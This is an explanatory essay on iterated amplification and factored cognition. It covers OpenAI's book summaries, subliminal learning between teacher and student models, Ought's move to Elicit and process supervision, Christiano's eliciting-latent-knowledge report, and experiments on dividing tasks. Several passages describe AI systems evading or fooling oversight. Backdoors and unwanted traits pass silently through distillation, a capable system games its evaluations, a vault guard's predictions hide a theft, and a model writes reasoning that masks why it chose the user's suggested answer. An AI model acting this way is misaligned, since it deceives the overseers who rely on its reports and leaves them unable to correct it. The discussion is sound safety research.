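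OpenAI hired people to write summaries for GPT-3 to imitate, and then to compare pairs of GPT-3's own summaries. The researchers used these comparisons to train GPT-3, by reinforcement learning, to write the kind of summary people preferred. A good summary had to be accurate and coherent and include the important points. For longer stretches of a book, it was also supposed to bring out larger themes.

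OpenAI's labelers judged each summary only against the text that GPT-3 had received. At the lowest level of the tree, this text was a passage from the book. Higher up, it was a set of GPT-3's earlier summaries, so a labeler could judge a summary of several chapters without having read them. The model's earlier work helped people supervise its later work, which is the central idea of amplification. This saved a great deal of time, because a labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as for a single piece.

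Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which it had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The best model received a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 percent, scores that labelers also gave to some human summaries. It also set a new record on BookSum, an existing test of book summarisation, but the earlier automatic systems it beat there were weaker than a person who had read the book.

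### What the pieces lost

The model's summaries often read like lists of events. In its summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, a version trained only by imitation jumped from the brutality of politics to a woman called Laura with advanced breast cancer, and then to policy in the Middle East. Laura may well be the most important person in the passage where she appears, but someone who had read the whole book would probably not give her two sentences of a one-paragraph summary.

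Other mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried that the summaries would lose themes that build up slowly. If resentment between two characters shows in a dozen small remarks, each remark may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage. Labelers higher up the tree couldn't recover the theme, because they saw only the summaries.

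This resembles the false claim about high-school activists in Ought's film-review experiment, where the evidence was also spread across several remarks. A better way of dividing the book might help with some of these problems, such as letting a model ask questions about earlier passages instead of only giving it fixed summaries. But Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to divide a book might not solve them all.

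Training on the upper levels of the tree also helped less than Wu and colleagues had hoped. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book, and on one joint summary of them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. It's encouraging that skills learned on small pieces transferred so well to larger ones. But iterated amplification depends on assisted supervision of larger tasks to improve the model, and here it helped little. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suspected poor input summaries and badly chosen training tasks, among other things, but had no good explanation for the decline and couldn't rule out a bug.

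The trial didn't include distillation across rounds. One model, GPT-3, handled every level of the tree, and extra training on passages generally improved its summaries one level up. But it learned from people's summaries and preferences for each piece, and nobody trained it to summarize a whole book in one pass. That would have been impossible because it could take in only 2,048 tokens and the books averaged more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues also said distillation wouldn't have saved much computation, since most of it went into summarizing the passages. Current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes the main obstacle to distillation but also much of the reason for dividing the novel.

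### How errors build up

Errors in the permutation task compound even with perfect distillation, because each answer depends on two from the level below. If distillation also spoils a fraction *e* of the correct answers at every level, and nothing repairs them, accuracy at level *n* is

*a*ₙ = (1 − *e*) × (*a*ₙ₋₁)²

If the initial look-ups are perfect, accuracy after *n* levels is (1 − *e*) to the power 2ⁿ − 1. Moving 64 steps takes six levels, so the power is 63. Accuracy then falls to about 53 percent if each level loses 1 percent, and to about 94 percent if each level loses 0.1 percent. Distillation therefore has to be very accurate in the early rounds, even if a 1 percent error rate would be harmless in most uses of the model.

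Christiano and colleagues measured how errors accumulated in their permutation experiment by tracking accuracy separately at each level. The learner was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the learner was one level below. Errors therefore accumulated, but the learner kept practising the easier questions, and the losses stayed small enough for the method to work.

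A good division can also correct errors. In the shortest-path task, the program got a candidate for the first point on a route from the learner, then got a second candidate either from the learner again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It checked that each candidate was next to the starting point, compared their distances, and kept the closer one, so a better second candidate could replace a bad first guess. People could build similar checks into their own divisions, but only where someone can tell a good subanswer from a bad one.

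Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, set out to study whether amplification and distillation raise or lower the rate of failure when the overseer itself sometimes fails. In his first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, the model learned to be more reliable than its overseer. This can happen when the overseer's mistakes are random. If nine in ten training examples give the right answer and the tenth gives an arbitrary wrong one, a learner that picks the most likely answer will usually be right. But it will copy a mistake that the overseer makes every time. Möhn found the result encouraging but said that such small experiments didn't yield many insights.

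*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes "error avalanching" in language models that learn addition from their own answers. Small mistakes enter the training data, the next version of the model learns them and makes more, and performance can collapse within a few rounds. The researchers delayed the collapse by having the model check its answers for consistency, but accumulated errors eventually ended the training.

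*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that moved on to longer and longer numbers. When the researchers added simulated errors to one round, the models tolerated them up to a point, and then accuracy crashed. A safety margin for errors may therefore work well for several rounds and then fail with little warning.

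Even without a collapse, repeated self-training may produce only limited gains. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested a model on puzzles in a small string-transformation language, where a program could check every answer exactly. Training on its own verified answers improved the model, but the gains didn't accelerate, and the model never exceeded what the original model could do with enough attempts at each puzzle. The model didn't divide the puzzles into subquestions, so the experiment didn't test amplification by a team, but it suggests that repeated training on good answers may mainly make existing abilities easier to use. Iterated amplification needs dividing questions to do more than that.

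In the book project, whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries of any individual type of piece. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated at each level. Labelers judged each summary against its input, which could also hide such errors. If a passage summary wrongly reported a marriage proposal, a chapter summary that repeated the mistake would still be faithful to its input. Wu and colleagues wanted labelers to consult the original text when necessary, but GPT-3's short memory and the complexity of the software made this impractical. They also didn't systematically measure how much the model's performance dropped when it worked from its own imperfect summaries instead of the inputs it had trained on.

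### Does trust carry over?

Christiano's safety proposal relies on an argument like a proof by induction, starting with a person we trust. If a trustworthy person and trustworthy assistants always form a trustworthy team, and a model that learns from a trustworthy team is always trustworthy, then the model stays trustworthy in every round. If either condition fails even once, the argument no longer holds for later rounds, because later models learn from teams that include the untrustworthy model.

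Neither the toy tasks nor the book project tested this argument. A network that can only compute permutations can give wrong answers but has no opportunity to deceive anyone. Labelers rated the book summaries for quality, not for whether the model was trying to help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well a similar process might work, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones in stages. In its numerical examples, the success rate is below 52 percent when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, a gap that would let a chess player win about ten games out of 11. But these figures come from modeling oversight as a game and don't measure what distillation does to a system's character.

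Research on subliminal learning provides more direct evidence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a properly formatted number and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, though the data from the teacher contained neither the instruction nor any words about animals.

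The teacher's liking for cats slightly changes which digits it chooses. If the student starts as a copy of the same model, the easiest way to reproduce those choices may be to shift in the same direction as the teacher, which also changes what the student says about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger) can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

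These findings matter for iterated amplification because its student normally starts as a copy of the models on the team that teaches it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. It also reports that the effect can pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. Iterated amplification also uses a wide range of questions. A developer could read every answer the team gave, find nothing wrong, and still train an unwanted trait into the next model.

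This makes Christiano's other safeguard, inspecting the new model's internal workings, more important. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* shows that some traits can be identified from the changes training made to a student, without access to the training data. The traits studied were fairly simple preferences, and a general willingness to deceive people could be much harder to recognise.

### How robust is the effect?

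Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. In the open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small addition to it. For a grid of weights *W*₀, LoRA learns two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, and uses

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

where α controls the size of the change and the rank *r* is the width of the thin grids. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

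The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. An untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in about 9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 21 percent of answers at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, and largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training. At rank 32, removing the standard line identifying the model as Qwen reduced the figure from 50 to 13 percent.

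This is good news for developers who would train all the weights in each round. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how that service works. A trait that appears only in certain conversations could also be harder to find in testing, since a model might pass every test whose opening instructions don't bring out the trait.

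Iterated amplification would train on useful answers rather than random numbers, and *Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It trained students on correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions from teachers with different attitudes to harm. In one example, a student of the harm-accepting teacher accepts a risk to people, while a student of the harm-avoiding teacher chooses the safer option. Training on correct answers can therefore pass on a teacher's attitude to harm as well as its ability to answer correctly. This partly supports Christiano's hopes, because a careful teacher may pass on some of its care without any examples written to teach it.

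A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's, not just the trait itself. For example, if a teacher prefers one colour, its student might come to prefer a different one. This is harmless with colours, but a model that learned something only close to honesty could be worse than one that learned nothing like it, if people trusted it more.

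*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one harmless trait through ten generations of distillation. The researchers looked for the trait in each model with a probe, a simple test applied to the model's internal activity. The signal dropped sharply in the first generation and then declined slowly, to about 58 percent of the teacher's level in the tenth. Extending the curve gives 51 percent after 30 generations and 45 percent after 100. The signal could remain even when the trait no longer showed in the model's behaviour.

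If trustworthiness faded at the same rate, a model would have lost a good part of it after ten rounds, and an unwanted trait would last just as long. But the researchers used one seven-billion-parameter model and three selected chains, and they couldn't tell whether the signal would eventually reach zero or level off. Each generation restarted from the same original model and learned from a single predecessor. In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of the model would work together between distillations, which could strengthen a trait, correct it or introduce a new one.

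## Why did Ought and Christiano change course?

By the time most of these distillation results appeared, Ought and Christiano had both turned to other work. Ought stopped its experiments with volunteers at the end of 2019 and began building software, first for forecasters and then for researchers. Christiano turned to a more theoretical problem, how to get a model to report the information it has. In a comment under Evans's 2020 update, Wei Dai asked what had happened to the human experiments and what that implied about safety schemes built on factored cognition. Nobody answered him there, but Ought explained its decision elsewhere over the next few years.

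### From volunteers to forecasters

Ought had been thinking about a product before its main experiments. In December 2018, it admitted that it had generally failed to explain its work clearly, and said it wanted to be clearer about how far it was a research lab and how far it was aiming at a product. Its mission, to find scalable ways of using machine learning to support and automate deliberation, was compatible with either. Its immediate plans were still those of a lab. It wanted to run more group experiments until they could provide substantial evidence, and to hire someone mainly to run them. It had recently received a two-year, $225,000 grant for factored cognition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

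Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built the first version of Elicit in 2020. That version was a tool for judgmental forecasting, which means making estimates when there is too little data to fit a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives the example of a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising this month. The decision depends on forecasts of revenue with and without the advertisements. Elicit let a forecaster break a question like this into parts, attach notes and probabilities to ranges of outcomes, and see what else those probabilities implied.

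At first the users did nearly all the thinking. Ought hoped that language models would gradually take over, suggesting single considerations and eventually whole ways to divide a question, while the user judged the suggestions. A user who couldn't evaluate a long chain of reasoning could still evaluate its parts. The product would therefore use factored evaluation, but the user, unlike many of Ought's judges, would know the overall question.

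Ought soon found that for many questions, the hard part of forecasting was the research, and better software for recording probabilities didn't help with that. During 2021 it rebuilt Elicit as a research assistant that uses language models to find, summarise and classify academic papers. About 1,500 people were using it each month by April 2022, according to Ought.

### The reasons Ought gave

Ought gave its fullest explanation in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. It said that in the human experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism for dividing it. People could reason about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether dividing the work was the wrong approach. The findings seemed "brittle", and Ought doubted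 they would hold in real use.

Weak results were part of the reason, in that Ought had learned less from the experiments than it wanted to, but it didn't say they had refuted factored cognition. The film-review experiment fits this description because its accuracy depended heavily on settings chosen after the fact.

A product made it easier to choose tasks, because the users brought their own. Researchers who review medical studies spend much of their time on questions such as whether a trial was double-blind, so Ought no longer had to guess whether such a question mattered. Ought also expected faster feedback from users than from experiments, and it thought somebody had to connect the theory to practice, especially if advanced AI might arrive soon. Another reason was that "as a team we just like building things." Ought hoped that a successful Elicit would lead other developers to copy its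 methods out of self-interest, even if they didn't care about safety.

Better language models are another documented reason for the change, but their timing limits how much they explain. One of Ought's founders called Elicit the natural continuation of the human experiments, and said that language models had since made it possible to study decomposition without human participants. GPT-3, the first language model that could plausibly do such work, came out in mid-2020, about half a year after the experiments ended. Its release therefore explains how Elicit developed better than why the experiments stopped. Even in August 2022, Ought considered models barely capable enough to stand in for crowd workers.

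The cost of human labour is harder to assess as a reason. In 2020 Ought wrote that "human work is too expensive", but it was explaining why people alone couldn't make good forecasts available to everyone. Judging by how slow the Mosaic sessions were, labour probably limited the experiments too. Larger trees would have needed many more hours from people who had practised working this way.

Ought also saw risks in doing research through a product. The features that users wanted most might teach it nothing about safety, and the best way to improve the product might sometimes be to use a larger model. Ought might also divide tasks out of habit when there was no need to.

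### Supervising the process

The change of method came with a new way of describing the goal. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome supervision to process supervision. Developers using outcome supervision train or check a system only on its final result, while those using process supervision train or check it on the steps it takes, each of which has to make sense to a person. Ought said the essay contained "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind.

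The James Webb Space Telescope shows why someone might trust a process without seeing results. No earlier copy had been tested in space, but engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought's example from the other end of the spectrum is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. It has separate networks for representing a position, predicting what follows a move and evaluating the result, but training adjusts all of them together to win games. The network that predicts the next state therefore need not represent anything a chess player would recognise.

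Most systems can fall anywhere between these extremes. A developer could train one network to turn questions directly into answers, or train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them, each on examples of people doing that step. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, is in between because it has recognisable steps but learned to write whatever queries led to highly rated answers.

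Ought had two arguments for supervising the process. The first was that some tasks produce results too late to learn from. A developer has to wait 30 years to train a model on the accuracy of its 30-year forecasts, but gets results within minutes when training one to keep people watching videos. If developers can train only on results, AI will become good at holding people's attention well before it becomes good at policy. The second argument was that a capable system might game its evaluations, and that it has less opportunity to do so if people understand its steps and each step is trained to do its own job well.

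Both arguments depend on factored cognition. Ought called reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones "the fundamental problem" in building a process-based system. In the 2022 session, it showed how a research assistant could do this. To find out whether a study was double-blind, the system splits the question into whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting and whether the researchers knew. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, and finally to whether a single paragraph states that there was one. A model can answer this last question, giving its confidence and the phrases that support its answer, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

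This is the tree from Ought's 2018 talk with a language model in place of the volunteers. The hardest job was dividing the question. Volunteers in Mosaic had to do this as they went along, but now a developer who knew the whole task did it and could take weeks. Ought expected the system to take over this job later, since deciding how to divide a task is itself a task.

### Weak points in the argument

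Ought acknowledged that the main difficulty was that a developer can almost always improve a system of separate steps, on any one measure, by training all the steps together for the final result. The steps then gradually lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced the structured systems those fields began with.

Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could resist this by examining proposed changes to itself. If a change would raise its scores but make a component impossible to understand, another part of the system would reject the change. Ought conceded that this makes process-based design much less stable than outcome-based design. The safeguard applies to one system at a time and needs a fairly clear line between components that have a role of their own and components that don't. It also doesn't stop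 a competitor from building the less transparent and more capable system, which is the competitiveness problem Christiano had raised about iterated amplification.

A commenter on the essay suggested that developers might do better to use their limited human supervision to specify the desired outcome more carefully. This objection is serious where outcomes are available, but weaker for a 30-year forecast, where even a perfect specification gives the developer nothing to train on for decades.

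In the 2022 session, a questioner asked what would stop the individual models from being untrustworthy. Ought answered that smaller models leave less room for hidden scheming, and that well-specified tasks make it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. It still expected to train whole systems on results to some extent, but thought that doing less of this would help. The questioner also worried that the combined system could be very effective at something its users didn't want. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection that trustworthy workers can carry out a harmful plan. Ought's replies were mostly about the individual models.

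### Iterated decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) described how Ought tried to apply these ideas to questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple division of the task and runs it on papers for which the correct answers are known. She looks through the intermediate steps to find where the wrong answers came from, changes the step that failed, and reruns the whole process. She might divide the step further, give it more context or reword its instructions.

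The researchers started with the method Elicit was using at the time. One model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and a version of GPT-3 answered from the top paragraph alone. They compared this baseline with their best version on papers they had not used for development.

| Task | Test items | Baseline | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
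| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large improvements, though some of the tests were small. The 40-point gain in describing placebos is eight more correct answers out of 20.

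Separate steps let the researchers see where the baseline had failed, whereas a developer who saw only the final answers would have had to guess which part to repair. All 14 trials that the baseline misclassified had used a placebo, and in every case the ranking step had missed the passage that showed this most clearly. The baseline also wrongly reported 51 times that a paper didn't mention how well participants kept to their treatment, and the ranking step was at fault every time. When the researchers picked out the right paragraphs for the model, its accuracy rose from 53 to 77 percent.

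It is less clear that finer division produced the gains. For the placebo question, the researchers wrote a set of steps that followed their own reasoning. The system listed the groups in the trial, described each one, asked whether any of them received a placebo, and then asked whether participants could have known which group they were in. It also asked the placebo question about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Together the two methods reached 98 percent, but almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph method. Whenever the system found a likely placebo group by following the researchers' steps, it then judged that participants might have known their group and concluded that the answer was unclear.

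The researchers also wrote a simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It classified 94 percent of the trials correctly, about two fewer out of 48 than the full system. But it correctly identified what the placebo was only 10 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the full system, so the language model did help with the harder question.

On the remaining tasks, the best version kept the baseline's two stages, choosing paragraphs and then answering. It did each of them better. To choose paragraphs, the researchers measured how readily the language model would continue with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the model gives the *t* words or word-pieces in this sentence the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the paragraph's score is their geometric mean:

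(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

A score near 1 means the model rates the paragraph as irrelevant, and a low score means it has detected relevant content. For the question about keeping to treatment, using this score raised the share of relevant paragraphs the system found from 9 to 76 percent and its accuracy from 53 to 61 percent. Showing the model a few expert-written answers raised accuracy to 70 percent. The examples helped because they showed how much detail an answer needed, such as the compliance figures as well as the statement that compliance was good.

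On this question, adding a step that reviewed the chosen paragraphs together and discarded some reduced accuracy from 61 to 54 percent. So did adding a step that inserted missing context into each paragraph, although that context helped the system identify the experiments in a paper. Paragraphs often named a trial's groups without saying which trial they belonged to, a smaller version of the missing-context problem that Ought's volunteers had faced. The researchers also found it generally better to give the answering model several paragraphs instead of one, which relaxes the restriction that factored cognition imposes.

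The same combination of methods also did best on the QASPER questions, which come from a different field. This is some evidence that the improvements weren't specific to medical trials.

The paper doesn't test process supervision where Ought most wanted to use it. The developers always had the correct answers and used them to decide which steps needed work. On Ought's own spectrum, they were improving the process by looking at outcomes, which nobody can do with a 30-year forecast. Reppert and colleagues also didn't distil the finished system into a single model, though they named distillation as one way to make complex divisions affordable. They expected that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision" on performance.

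Ought released a tool and a tutorial connected with this work in September 2022. The tool, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), is a free Python library that records every call a program makes to a language model. A developer can open the record as a tree, compare all the calls to one step in a table, and inspect the exact instructions behind a strange answer. With hundreds or thousands of calls for a single paper, finding an error would otherwise take a long time. The tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, covers how to build systems for recursive question-answering, debate and verification, and is written for programmers.

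### Elicit becomes a company

In April 2022, a reader asked whether Ought should put less weight on commercial success and more on safe design. Ought replied that as a non-profit it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Four months later, it said that balancing research against the product would probably be harder for a for-profit organisation. At the time, it was experimenting with user donations, and said it might launch more commercial products separately.

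In September 2023, Ought spun Elicit off into a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company and transferred most of its staff there. Ought (2023) said that this would allow Elicit to raise money and grow, and that Ought's share in the company made the sale financially prudent. Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Christiano, three board members without a financial interest in the company, made the decision.

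Ought cited a general need to raise money as a reason for the separation. The EA Forum's page on Ought lists about $9 million in grants up to July 2022, of which $5 million came from the Future Fund. That fund depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022. Losing the prospect of further grants from its largest donor may well have made private investors more attractive to Ought, but this connection is an inference.

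Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding, about as much in one round as Ought had received in all those grants. By the organisations' own count, monthly users grew from 1,500 in early 2022 to 10,000 that August and 200,000 at the time of the announcement. Elicit raised another $22 million in February 2025. It now searches more than 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trial records, and sells subscriptions alongside a free version. The user figure now cited is more than two million researchers, which presumably comes from the company and can't be compared with the monthly numbers.

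User numbers are evidence that people find Elicit useful, but only weak evidence of how often its answers are right. In 2022 Ought relied on users marking wrong answers, checks by contractors and its own use of the tool. Users reported saving one to two hours a week. Ought thought it would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, perhaps a randomised trial, which could show whether researchers who use Elicit reach better conclusions or just reach them faster.

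Elicit's 2023 announcement described three stages: finding relevant papers, extracting key information and organising it into concepts. A user can check each stage, for instance by comparing an extracted figure with the paper. Ought's idea of process supervision also required developers to train each step for its own job rather than for the final result. A product's list of features doesn't show whether its developers still train it this way. They would have a commercial reason to stop if a current model, which can read a whole paper at once, gave better answers without the intermediate steps.

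### Christiano and eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that began with theoretical work on AI safety. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published its first technical report, on what they called eliciting latent knowledge.

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers possible actions and predicts what the vault's cameras would show after each one. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the cameras. The system's internal model may include the theft, because predicting the footage well requires modeling what happens in the room. But people looking at the predicted footage would still see a diamond.

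The obvious remedy, training the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", may not make it honest. People can supply correct answers for simple cases and hope that the system stays honest in difficult ones, but at least two kinds of system would do equally well in training: one that reports what it knows about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person who saw the footage would say. Their answers agree as long as people aren't fooled, so the training examples can't separate them. They disagree when the picture is in front of the camera, which is when people need the honest answer.

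Amplification is a natural response, and the report considers a similar strategy in which people use AI assistants to understand the situation better, notice subtler tricks and supply correct answers for harder cases. Christiano and his co-authors objected that training might give a model knowledge that people and their assistants couldn't reach through explicit investigation. A model can become very good at predicting something even if no one, including a large team of its predecessors, can work out the reasons step by step, and a team supervising such a model would lack some of its knowledge.

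They didn't claim that this would usually happen. Christiano's method in this period was to propose a training strategy, look for a plausible story in which it fails, and then try to find a strategy that avoids the failure. A single convincing story was enough reason to keep looking, even if the strategy would work in most cases. This standard was much stricter than Ought's, since Ought counted a partial move towards understandable steps as useful progress.

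The objection resembles the obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano had described a year earlier. Both concern knowledge that nobody can turn into a series of checkable steps. The obfuscated arguments problem seems more likely than the relay or Mosaic to have influenced Christiano's change of direction, although this is again an inference.

Wentworth puts more weight on the experiments. He recalled that Christiano's fallback plan was to go "back to more foundational research", and added in 2022 that Christiano had by then basically done so. Eliciting latent knowledge is certainly more foundational, so the recollection fits what happened, but it is weaker evidence about why Christiano changed course. The argument in the 2021 report would hold even if Ought's volunteers had solved every puzzle, because it is about what a model could learn that no group of people could discover.

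Christiano also kept working with Ought. He discussed the 2022 essay with its staff, contributed ideas about dividing tasks to the 2023 paper, and served on the board that approved the sale. Ought considered the two lines of work complementary, because the more of a system's reasoning happens in steps that people can read, the less they have to extract from inside a model.

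## Do language models do better when a task is divided?

Language models avoid several of the difficulties Ought had with volunteers. Copies of one model are identical, a developer can give them all the same instructions, and thousands of trials are affordable. Researchers can therefore test the same model on the same task both whole and divided, a comparison that the relay and Mosaic lacked.

Dividing tasks has had mixed results. It has helped most with texts that are too long for a model to read well, and with long procedures whose steps somebody already knew. When a model can handle the whole task at once, dividing it has often lowered accuracy and usually raised the cost. The factored cognition hypothesis is also much easier to satisfy if a researcher who understands the task supplies the steps, as Ought's developers did in iterated decomposition, than if the workers have to find the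 steps themselves.

### Three ways to divide the work

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use the example of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. A model can write a chain of thought, noting that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and then answer yes. This divides the work into steps, but the model sees the whole question and everything it has written so far. Good results from a chain of thought are therefore weak evidence of how well models work without that context.

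With separate calls, one copy of the model receives only the question of when The Shins formed, and another receives only the question about Paramore. Neither prompt includes the comparison between the two bands. This design is the closest to Mosaic.

With delegation, a lead model keeps track of the overall question, decides which parts to give to other copies, and combines their answers. It plays the role of H, the person in Christiano's training loop. How much information the other copies have depends on what the lead model sends them.

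### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of factored cognition in language models when GPT-3 was still current. GPT-3 had to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 after seeing ten examples. In one version, the examples showed every step, and GPT-3 then wrote out its own steps. In the other, the examples showed only the answers, and GPT-3 had to answer without writing any steps.

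| Levels of nesting | Accuracy with steps | Accuracy without steps | Malformed outputs with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 46% |

Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, because the model does a fixed amount for each piece of text. To check whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the direct questions with spaces to the same length as the versions with steps. Accuracy fell slightly, so the content of the steps mattered.

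Accuracy with steps still dropped quickly. To see whether independent errors can explain the drop, we need the number of operations at each depth. One level contains two, a multiplication and an addition or subtraction. EleutherAI's sample expressions contain four each, which fits two such pairs, one inside the other. Three levels would then contain six. An accuracy of 66 percent on two operations implies about 81 percent on each, and independent errors would give

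0.66² ≈ 44 percent at two levels, and 0.66³ ≈ 29 percent at three.

GPT-3 did worse than this, with 39 and 17 percent. (If each extra level added only one operation, the predictions would be 54 and 44 percent, and the gap would be larger.)

Most of the gap comes from malformed outputs, which had unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of steps. If none of these ended in the right answer, GPT-3 solved 69, 53 and 32 percent of the remaining problems at the three depths. Starting from 69 percent, independent errors would give similar rates of 48 and 34 percent at the other two depths. GPT-3's arithmetic therefore seems to have been about as reliable in deep expressions as in shallow ones. It had more trouble copying out the rest of the expression at every step, which is a drawback of working in a single context.

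EleutherAI also tried splitting the task into separate calls to GPT-3, using functions defined in terms of other functions. One call listed the values needed, further calls worked them out, and another combined them. Accuracy at the three depths was 22, 5.7 and 0.9 percent, against 2.8, 0.6 and zero when the task wasn't divided. The sample instructions for combining values contain a mistake that may have lowered accuracy. They supply the value 5 for one function and then calculate with 44, the correct value. If the real runs used these instructions, they gave GPT-3 an example of ignoring the subanswers it received.

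In both tests, the rules of arithmetic fix the order of the steps, and EleutherAI demonstrated those steps. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer choices, GPT-3 had to choose the calculations itself. It scored between 20.8 and 22.5 percent with or without examples of reasoning, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

### Isolation makes reasoning more faithful and less accurate

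A model's written steps may not have produced its answer. If a user mentions that she thinks the answer is B, a model may choose B and write an argument for it that never refers to her remark. Supervising the process then helps little, because the supervisor would be checking reasons that had no effect on the answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether separate calls reduce the problem. Their model, which shared a base with Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrote a list of subquestions. Fresh copies of the model answered the subquestions that didn't depend on others. The model inserted these answers into the remaining subquestions, and the process repeated. A final call received the original question with all the subanswers. For comparison, the researchers had the model write the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. They used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice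 tests.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Accuracy was 4.2 points lower with separate contexts than with a chain of thought. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7 percent, so using separate contexts lost about two thirds of the benefit of reasoning. But separate contexts did better when the user suggested a wrong answer, with accuracy of about 73 percent compared with about 65 percent for chain of thought. These two figures come from subtracting the last row of the table from the first.

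The middle column helps to explain why. Writing subquestions in one context made the model more vulnerable to the user's suggestion, so the protection came from answering them in separate contexts, not from the question-and-answer format. If a copy is asked only when a band formed, its context doesn't include the conclusion the user prefers. The format alone, however, produced most of the sensitivity to mistakes.

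These measures are indirect. A model that changes its answer after someone corrupts its reasoning must be using that reasoning, but it may be using other things too, and the researchers could not observe its real reasons. In another test, where the correct choice in every worked example was A, the three methods hardly differed. The experiment also covered only one model, now several generations old.

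The model divided the task itself, guided by 14 worked examples. The researchers had revised these examples to fix failures they noticed, such as subquestions that made no sense out of context. The model still wrote some subquestions like this, and when a copy of the model couldn't answer one, the original sometimes repeated it without rewording it.

### Texts too long to read at once

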